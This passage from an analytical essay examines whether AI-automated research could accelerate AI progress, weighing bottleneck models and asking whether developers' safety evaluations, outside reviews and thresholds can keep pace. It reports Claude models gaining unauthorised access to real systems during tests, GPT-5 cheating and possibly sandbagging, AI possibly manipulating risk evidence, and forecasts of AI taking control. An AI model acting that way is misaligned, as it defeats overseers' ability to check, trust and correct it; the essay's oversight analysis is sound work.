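The loop might also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. It can't fall below 50 until someone improves the other process. During the first few steps, a developer might easily mistake the spurt for the start of an explosion.

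### Extrapolating from METR's findings

Cotra thinks METR's assessment suggests much faster progress than most outside researchers had expected. She compares a tenfold researcher uplift to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

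An example shows how a doubled pace could lead there so soon. Suppose that Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at its old pace, and that it makes each further two years' worth twice as fast as the last. The next four steps would take six months, three months, six weeks and about three weeks, so eight years' worth of progress would fit into a little over eleven months. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, the same eleven months would bring less than two years' worth. METR's comparison of one period with another is compatible with both scenarios.

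To compound at that rate, the pace would have to double over the equivalent of two years of progress at the old pace, which is a little over five doublings of efficiency at 4.5 months each. In the growth model, with r at 1.4 and no extra compute, that would require AI to do about 90 per cent of the research. AI's share seems to be much lower now, even counting work that people and AI do together. So the extrapolation depends less on how strong the loop is now than on AI taking over most of the remaining research within months.

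Mowshowitz reads the data much as Cotra does. He writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and that there are "no clear bottlenecks", though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. He allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or companies could choose to stop. As support, he quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data on automation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation is more relevant than the doubled pace alone because it directly concerns the share of research done by AI, but that share may rise more slowly once AI has taken over the easier work.

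The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward after METR's report. Its members had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the world's best human team. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

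Sceptics can object that these forecasts rest on few models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. He answers that unreleased models' scores rule this out and raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. But even a lasting increase in the pace of progress is not evidence that the pace will keep rising.

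METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so the evidence would also fit a narrower acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will improve rapidly at work a computer can check, including much of AI engineering, while its judgement and broader abilities lag behind. Progress on benchmarks could then compound without producing superintelligence in the usual sense.

Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess estimate of r, remains among the more sceptical. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two still agreed that even a 20 per cent chance calls for a serious plan.

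The recent record doesn't strongly support either slow or fast forecasts, but forecasters have lately tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, whose definition of slow takeoff shaped the earlier debate, now thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. These revisions are largely responses to the same METR report,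 so they are not independent evidence.

### A steep curve without a gap

Inputs don't jump even in the growth model's fastest case. Efficiency rises smoothly with cumulative research whether r is 2, 1 or 0.5, though more steeply when r is higher. Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity could therefore hold throughout a software intelligence explosion.

The value of r affects whether oversight can keep up. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the eighth takes about sixteen days. A team that needs six months to study each doubling falls behind during the second. If r is 1, the same team keeps up for as long as growth stays steady.

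A feedback loop that fades can still move too fast for a safety team at first. Suppose handing the research to AI makes it ten times faster overnight, and r is only 0.5. The first doubling of efficiency takes eighteen days instead of six months, and the next three take about five weeks, ten weeks and five months, so efficiency rises sixteenfold in nine months. The fifth doubling takes almost ten months, which is longer than a doubling took before the handover, but the safety team already has four doublings to catch up on when it begins.

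## Bottlenecks that could keep automated research gradual

In its simplest form, the growth model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research output. Sceptics doubt this because research also needs inputs such as chips, time and good judgement, which extra AI researchers may not be able to supply. If one of these stays scarce, it may hold back research however many AI systems a company runs.

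### Amdahl's law and code review

Amdahl's law, which Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the simplest version of the argument. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI made its share a hundred times faster instead, the project would be about 4.8 times as fast. However fast AI does its share, the project can't be more than five times as fast, because the rest of the work would still take 20 days.

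Anthropic met this limit when its engineers could no longer review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. An automated reviewer based on Claude now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so AI review adds something to human review. To know whether it could replace human review, Anthropic would also need to count the bugs that people catch and the AI misses.

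The argument's weakest assumption is that the slow part stays the same size. If AI took over half of the remaining 20 days of work at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 19 days instead of 28. A company that can see what is slowing its work has a strong incentive to automate that part next. Anthropic thinks that finding and fixing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

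### Compute for experiments

Compute is harder to replace than a reviewer because researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, and tests need chips. Whether a chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

Economists distinguish substitutes from complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes, since someone with plenty of one hardly needs the other. Left and right shoes are complements, and a thousand left shoes are little use with a single right one. The CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") covers both cases and everything between them:

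Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), which Cotra used to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

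Complements put a ceiling on progress. Hold compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
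| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI used this model to argue against a lasting software explosion, in a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but noted that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy. In American manufacturing, σ is about 0.7, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Epoch AI concluded that a bottleneck that strong would end the explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

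The ceilings are also sensitive to α. If a small increase in compute helped only a third as much today as a small increase in labour, α would be 0.25, and the ceiling in the second row would rise from 5.7 to 32.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can substitute one for the other will buy more compute per employee, and σ measures the strength of that response.

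Their baseline estimate was 2.58, so a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of labour went with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. That makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In this case, scarce compute does not prevent an explosion, and whether one happens depends on the returns to research effort.

But as models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments, meaning tests on the scale of the largest training runs, in place of raw compute. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, neither experiments nor labour can substitute for the other. An explosion would then require discoveries to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could cause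 an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The two results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. That looks like substitution when compute is getting cheaper, but like spending that companies could not avoid when each experiment is getting more expensive.

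Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

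### Getting more from each experiment

In his Forethought post, Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck than manufacturing data imply. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, which have no obvious equivalent in a washing machine factory. They could also choose experiments better, stop failing ones early, and make every part of the software more efficient.

Better algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson answers that the number of these the world had enough compute to run fell significantly over ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good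 argument against treating near-frontier experiments as essential, though they could still matter a great deal.

Economic estimates of σ also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. These estimates measure the effect of having more workers rather than cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimated bottlenecks are also weaker over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. Reorganising might take people years, but Davidson suggests that fast AI systems could do it in days or weeks.

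He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would matter little until late in an explosion. In the table, however, those two values already give speeds that differ threefold once labour has grown a thousandfold. His forecast is less confident than his list of replies might suggest, as he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without extra hardware.

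Companies can also respond to a compute bottleneck by buying compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that more productive researchers give a company a strong reason to expand its research compute in proportion. With the exponents in Redwood Research's model, quadrupling the speed of labour makes research a little over twice as fast, or four times as fast if research compute quadruples too. Allowing for such an expansion cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, which is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, an interruption in the supply of chips would slow Anthropic more than METR's figure implies.

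### From eight times the code to research output

Coding is only part of research, so the rest of the job may be holding researchers back. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, calculated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer implied about researcher uplift. Let M be the rise in code output and β the share of research time spent on coding before AI. Under Cobb-Douglas, if AI helps with nothing except code, the uplift is:

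U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The uplift is about the same whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, with σ at 0.5, researchers move time out of coding and into the work that is slowing them down. AI must then have made coding 23 times as fast to yield eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.75. If they are close substitutes, with σ at 3, researchers now spend 95 per cent of their time coding, AI has made it only 4.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 3.07. Data on how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would show which case is closer to the truth.

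Amdahl's law corresponds to a σ of zero. If half of all research time were spent coding and every project needed code in the same proportion, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code rules out this strict version of the law, unless three-quarters of the code contributes nothing to research.

Much of this code may contribute little. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 after adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 and for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code. Researchers may also build things that are fun or convenient but barely useful, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks. If AI used 1.5 times as many lines for the same function, and half of the remaining output were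 worthless, real code output would have risen only 2.7-fold and the uplift would be about 1.6.

The uplift also depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. It is about 1.9 if coding took 30 per cent of research time, and about 4.3 if it took 70 per cent. The calculation could also underestimate the uplift, because it ignores any help with reading, planning or analysis. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 seems reasonable for the spring of 2026, but the objections are strong enough that the code figures alone can't establish even a twofold uplift.

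### Research judgement

Someone still has to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. If AI remains poor at these decisions, human judgement could become the bottleneck.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on work with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended work. They note that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use the first kind, so those tests could show rapid progress even if AI barely improved at open-ended work. As evidence, they cite AI agents' research papers that expert reviewers rejected. They plan to repeat such open-ended tests regularly with better models, which is sensible because one early failure doesn't show how long the gap will last.

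Anthropic replies that poor judgement would not prevent a large acceleration, and estimates that setting direction makes up a "single-digit fraction" of the work. Under Amdahl's law, if people had to do 9 per cent of the work at their old speed and everything else became instant, research would be about eleven times as fast, or twenty times as fast if they had to do 5 per cent.

This assumes that directing research doesn't take more work as the amount of research grows. Ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results to interpret, and Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas than they can pursue. If researchers decide in a hurry, they may waste much of the extra work. The share of working time a task takes is also a poor measure of its importance, since a few decisions can determine whether a year of experiments was worth running.

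Judgement might also be an ordinary skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once failed at and later learned. The early test results fit this view, but Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose research problems.

### The length of training runs

Extra researchers can't make a training run finish sooner unless they find a way to shorten it. Suppose a new model takes four months of research followed by a two-month training run. If research becomes ten times faster, the four months shrink to twelve days and the whole cycle falls from six months to about two and a half, but faster research alone could not bring it below two. Experiments have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ten week-long experiments that each build on the one before take ten weeks,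 however many agents are available.

Better algorithms can shorten the run. With a method four times as efficient, the company could train the same model on the same chips in about two weeks. It could also keep improving an existing model through post-training or, if it had the compute, try many variants of an experiment at once.

A company might keep the two-month run and use the more efficient method to train a much stronger model. New models would still arrive at least two months apart, but each would differ more from the last. The length of training runs therefore limits how often models arrive but not how much they change, and a developer hoping to learn from each model needs both to be limited.

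### Data from the real world

Some knowledge takes time to collect. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. If models need knowledge of that kind to keep improving, progress might slow to the pace at which it can be collected.

A shortage of real-world data probably limits AI research less than it limits medicine. A proposed training method can be tested on a computer, and models can practise mathematics and programming on problems that a computer marks. Davidson mentions a "data flywheel", in which models help to generate the data for training their successors, as one possible way around scarce compute. However, tasks without a clear answer give models a weaker signal to learn from. The shortage would therefore do little to slow the feedback loop itself, but it may make progress uneven, with models becoming excellent AI engineers while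 they remain mediocre at running a hospital.

### Chips and electricity

Anthropic says that chip production, the electricity grid or the connections between chips could limit progress more than intelligence does. It also can't rule out a shock that cuts the supply of compute or power. AI researchers can do little about these limits quickly, because factories and power stations take time to build.

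Supply limits restrict how fast a company can add chips, but it keeps the chips it already has, and a software intelligence explosion needs only those. The compute supply is also currently growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which alone would raise effective research input about 1.6-fold annually.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, so the pace of progress would halve if compute growth stopped. AI would have to double the pace of algorithmic progress to make up for it. Even that might not be enough, because Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

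### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

Kapoor and colleagues are best known for a different bottleneck, the speed of human and organisational change, which they expect to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's abilities do. For example, AI might find drug candidates much faster while clinical trials still take years. They then ask whether regulators and institutions could speed up trials without losing what makes them useful.

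Their argument is about what happens after a capability exists. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it. Their view therefore allows for very fast research inside a laboratory and slow change in hospitals and courts. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to ordinary uses of AI, but it helps much less with a model that is dangerous inside the company that built it.

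### METR's search for a bottleneck

According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is the only finding here from outsiders who had seen a frontier company's internal data, so it deserves considerable weight. But Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from checking which limits METR considered or how close they were.

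The finding is also compatible with a fairly low ceiling. In the table, ten times the labour makes software progress 2.4 times as fast if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2 times as fast if there is no ceiling. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times. A bottleneck that would eventually hold software progress below six times its present pace could therefore be almost undetectable today.

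### When a bottleneck gives way

A bottleneck keeps progress gradual if it eases slowly and nobody can speed that up. The supply of chips comes closest to meeting this description, since it grows as manufacturers build factories. But a company short of compute may accumulate ideas it can't test, and a large delivery of chips would let it test the best of them at once. In that case, the shortage would have delayed progress and then made it more abrupt.

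Limits that come from what AI can't yet do are less dependable. In an October 2026 model, Tadepalli assumes that the share of research only people can do shrinks as AI improves. As in the ten-step example, the last few percentage points matter most. By Amdahl's law, research can go at most five times as fast as before if 20 per cent of it still needs people, and at most a hundred times as fast if 1 per cent does.

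When AI removes one bottleneck, the size of the speedup depends on how soon research meets the next one. Suppose that human judgement has held research to five times its old speed, and AI then learns to supply that judgement. The pace would barely change if compute limited software progress to 5.7 times the old speed, but it could suddenly rise more than sixfold if compute allowed 32 times. Several modest bottlenecks at similar levels would therefore protect a developer better than one severe bottleneck that AI might remove.

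Even a permanent bottleneck might not slow AI progress soon enough for the safety plans. In Epoch AI's comparison with manufacturing, software progress can never exceed 5.7 times its present pace. If software and growth in compute each account for half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing as before, the overall pace could still rise to about 3.3 times its present level. That is well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, and a step in capability that now takes a year would take less than four months.

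## Whether evaluation and oversight can keep pace

If AI progress went three times as fast, safety teams would have a third of the time to study each step in capability. Whether they could keep up depends on how often a developer tests its models and how quickly it acts on the results, and safety frameworks set much of that schedule.

### From multiples of compute to scheduled reports

Early frameworks called for developers to retest their models when effective compute had grown by a set multiple. The multiple was four in Anthropic's 2023 policy, two in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, and six in Google DeepMind's first framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month limit between tests, mainly to catch improvements made after the initial training.

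Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable", which meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Anthropic explained that it wanted both triggers because it could estimate the growth in effective compute during pre-training but had no good measure of the later improvements. It hoped to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month.

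Anthropic set the six-month limit in October 2024, doubling its old interval after it completed a round of tests three days late. It said it was not worried about the missing sixfold buffer because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale". That describes how capabilities change as inputs grow, so it does not justify a longer interval in months, which is safe only if the pace of progress in calendar time stays about the same. Anthropic added that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

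The rules now in force, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer use a multiple of compute. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models as they stood on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days earlier. It also analyses an individual model in either of two cases:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed.
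- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when staff start using the model. If no model meets either condition, the newest public analysis can be seven months out of date by the time the next Risk Report appears.

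Anthropic also reviews models before internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this review as much shorter than the main one and consisting mostly of discussions among senior staff, who have to rely largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first gave Model 2, a strong model it has kept internal, to a limited group with tighter controls. Mowshowitz thinks the main review should come before wide internal use, though he accepts that this would be expensive. His argument is especially good for research models, because they can speed up development from the first day staff use them.

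OpenAI's current framework requires the company to test frontier models before releasing them, and also covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Google may test more often if progress speeds up, but has not committed to an interval.

### How much changes between tests

Anthropic's estimate of past progress, a 35-fold gain in effective compute each year, shows what these intervals mean. If progress runs at *a* times that pace, effective compute grows over *T* years by a factor of:

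35^(a × T)

| Pace | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time for a fourfold increase | Time for a sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 2.4-fold | 6-fold | 4.7 months | 6 months |
| Twice as fast | 6-fold | 35-fold | 2.3 months | 3 months |
| Five times as fast | 85-fold | 7,200-fold | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |

At the old pace, a sixfold buffer would have covered almost exactly six months of growth. If the pace doubles, six months bring as much growth as a year did at the old pace, and if it increases fivefold, as much as two and a half years did.

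With a compute trigger, the next test comes after a fourfold increase in compute, so faster progress shortens the time between tests without increasing the amount of change between them. With a calendar trigger, the time between tests is fixed, so the amount of change grows as progress speeds up.

Anthropic's compute trigger would have adjusted to faster progress less well than the table suggests, because the 35-fold figure includes improvements after pre-training, which did not count toward the trigger. Without them, the old average was about 12-fold a year. The trigger would have fired roughly every 6.7 months at that pace, and every six weeks at five times the pace. If automated research mainly improved post-training, the trigger might have fired hardly any more often, and the six-month limit would have been the only protection.

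Even a perfect compute trigger only determines when testing starts. Suppose progress is five times as fast as before and each assessment takes one team two months. Over a year, the trigger would fire about thirteen times, while the team would complete six assessments. The company could hire more teams and run assessments in parallel, but it would still train the next two models before it had results for the current one.

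### How long reviews and repairs take

In one quick check, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and it called the assessment preliminary. It also used trends from earlier models, which are less helpful if the trend is changing.

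Full outside reviews have taken longer. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it reviewed. Its review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research appeared in May.

Anthropic's August Risk Report described the company's models as of 15 July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that section on 20 October, about fourteen weeks later, although the review was "relatively lightweight" and relied on the report alone. METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. By then Anthropic had already produced system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

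The review took up only part of that time. Anthropic did not publish the report until mid-August, and the November review drew on METR's much larger investigation of the company, which ran until the end of October. A quicker review would probably have been less informative. But a government that wanted an independent opinion of the July models would have had to wait until the autumn.

Anthropic's current policy sets a faster timetable for outside review. It applies when a report on highly capable models is significantly redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If the board receives the report by the day of publication and everyone meets these deadlines, the comments appear at most 67 days after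 the coverage date.

Finding and repairing a fault can take longer than any review. In three security incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that one of these, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the company was still analysing the three incidents on 31 August. The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats.

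A fourfold increase in effective compute took about 142 days at the old average pace. Dividing 142 by the length of a check gives the fastest pace at which the check would end before the next such increase:

| Check or repair | Length | Growth meanwhile, at twice the old pace | Fastest pace it can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Mythos 5.1 | 14 days | 1.3-fold | 10 times the old pace |
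| METR's review of the sabotage report | 29 days | 1.8-fold | 4.9 times |
| Full assessment, as Anthropic hoped in 2025 | About 30 days | 1.8-fold | 4.7 times |
| Outside review on the current timetable | Up to 67 days | 3.7-fold | 2.1 times |
| Misalignment review, from the coverage date | 97 days | 6.6-fold | 1.5 times |
| Automated research review, from the coverage date | 113 days | 9-fold | 1.3 times |
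| Extending the filters to contractors' chats | About 11 months | About 680-fold | 0.4 times |

The developer's own assessments could therefore keep pace with a considerable acceleration if they actually take a month, but outside reviews could keep pace with much less. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, the two autumn reviews were already too slow, and even the official timetable would be only just fast enough. The comparison is rough because METR used benchmarks and a different baseline.

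Some of the evidence in these reviews also takes time to accumulate. METR's May review relied partly on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field, and a lack of reports is stronger evidence after three months than after three weeks. Faster computers can't shorten that wait, so a developer that replaces its models every few weeks will have little evidence of this kind for any of them.

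### Tests that models outgrow

A test is useful only while some models fail it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring close to the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests. According to METR, Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research.

Outside testers have the same difficulty. The Decoder reported that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, which put Claude Mythos Preview at the edge of what METR could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

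Faster progress makes saturation worse because models outgrow each test sooner and its replacement takes longer to build. Testers ideally measure a task's length by having skilled people do it. If the most capable models start at 16-hour tasks and the length doubles every four months, testers will need tasks of about 128 hours after a year, more than three working weeks each. If it doubles every two months, they will need tasks of about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year, and models will have moved on to longer tasks before a skilled person finishes the first one.

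Developers can build evaluations from their past work. Mowshowitz describes CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve. The company already knows the answers, so nobody has to do the tasks again. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

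That leaves some room, but perhaps not for long. The best score rose eight points in roughly three months, from spring to mid-July. At that rate, a model would reach 85 per cent in about eight months, or four if progress were twice as fast. The rise may be exaggerated because Anthropic left out tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, which lowered that model's score.

On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. The two measures therefore give different estimates of how much had changed since the previous models. A developer that used the general index to decide how often to test could notice an improvement in research ability too late.

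### Thresholds that become clear afterwards

METR's judgement that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's acceleration threshold became public sixteen weeks after the coverage date. Until then, outsiders had only Anthropic's own figures for the acceleration, which were less than twofold in August and, as Mowshowitz notes, at least 1.5-fold in the Opus 5.5 system card in late September.

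Part of this delay is unavoidable for any threshold based on speed. Evaluators can learn what a model can do from its own score, but they need scores from several models to detect a change of pace. METR's estimate covers about a year of progress since October 2025. At twice the old average, effective compute grows about 1,200-fold in a year, so the evidence becomes convincing only after most of the growth it was meant to help detect early.

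Anthropic can answer that it meant the threshold to come before the point of danger. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company calls the threshold a "potential early warning". Its main concern is a feedback loop that multiplies effective compute by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. On this view, a few months' delay is tolerable as long as the dangerous stage is much further off.

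How early the warning comes depends on the baseline rate of progress. Doubling the rate squares the yearly multiple, so the old 35-fold average becomes about 1,200-fold, which is inside Anthropic's range. The current policy illustrates its definition with a ninefold baseline, which becomes only 81-fold and leaves more room below that range. Unless Anthropic publishes the baseline it actually uses, outsiders can't tell how much warning there would be.

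Changes to the rules make it even harder to judge a threshold in retrospect. Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and early July 2026. The last revision reworded the research threshold and took effect a week before the coverage date. Mowshowitz expects developers to change or get around a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it. He also expects them to act on an obviously dangerous model that has not technically crossed one, but he still wants them to honour the thresholds they set in advance.

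### Faster tests, wider margins and slower releases

The most direct response to faster AI progress is to automate testing. AI can already run benchmarks and read far more of a model's output than people can. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR added that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take "considerable work".

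The gain depends on how much of an assessment AI can take over. If half of a 30-day assessment consists of running tests and AI makes that half ten times faster, the assessment takes 16.5 days, and the fastest pace it can match rises from 4.7 to about 8.6 times the old average. But people would still spend 15 days interpreting the results and deciding what to do, so further gains would require automating those judgements too.

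Having AI do the judging would require trust in that AI. Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, because AI systems might have manipulated the evidence. Checking for manipulation would use up some of the time that automation saves.

Continuous monitoring avoids fixed intervals. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour. This could reveal in hours a problem that a scheduled review would find after months. However, monitoring is better at showing what a model has done than what it could do. Existing monitoring also misses some misbehaviour, and people still have to investigate each alarm and repair the fault.

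A wider safety margin lets a developer act before a model reaches a threshold, so a slow review does less harm. But the margin needed grows much faster than the pace of progress. To cover six months, a developer needs a 6-fold margin at the old average pace, a 35-fold margin at twice that pace and a 7,200-fold margin at five times that pace. With a 7,200-fold margin, the developer would have to add safeguards when a model was still two and a half years from the threshold at the old pace. It would also have to predict abilities across a 7,200-fold increase. In 2024, Anthropic could not confidently predict them across a 6-fold increase.

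A slower release gives outside testers and the public more time. Axios reported that Anthropic planned to hold Model 2 back altogether. Holding a model back limits misuse by customers, but it does not give the company's own reviewers more time if staff use the model to build its successor.

To give reviewers enough time, a developer would have to delay each increase in capability until they had finished reviewing the last one. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for a limited form of this delay. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. A company that waited for a 113-day review after every fourfold increase could progress at no more than about 1.3 times the old pace, even if its automated researchers could achieve five times. With a 30-day review, it could progress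 at almost five times the old pace.

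## Using AI to speed up safety research

If AI leaves safety teams less time to study each model, it might make up for this by speeding up their work too. All three companies partly rely on this answer. Google DeepMind's plan depends on it, OpenAI gives alignment research as one reason to build an automated researcher, and Anthropic considers it increasingly important to automate alignment research so that safety can "keep pace". The argument has four premises:

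- AI that speeds up capabilities research can speed up safety research as well.
- Companies will give safety research enough computing power and attention.
- People can trust the results.
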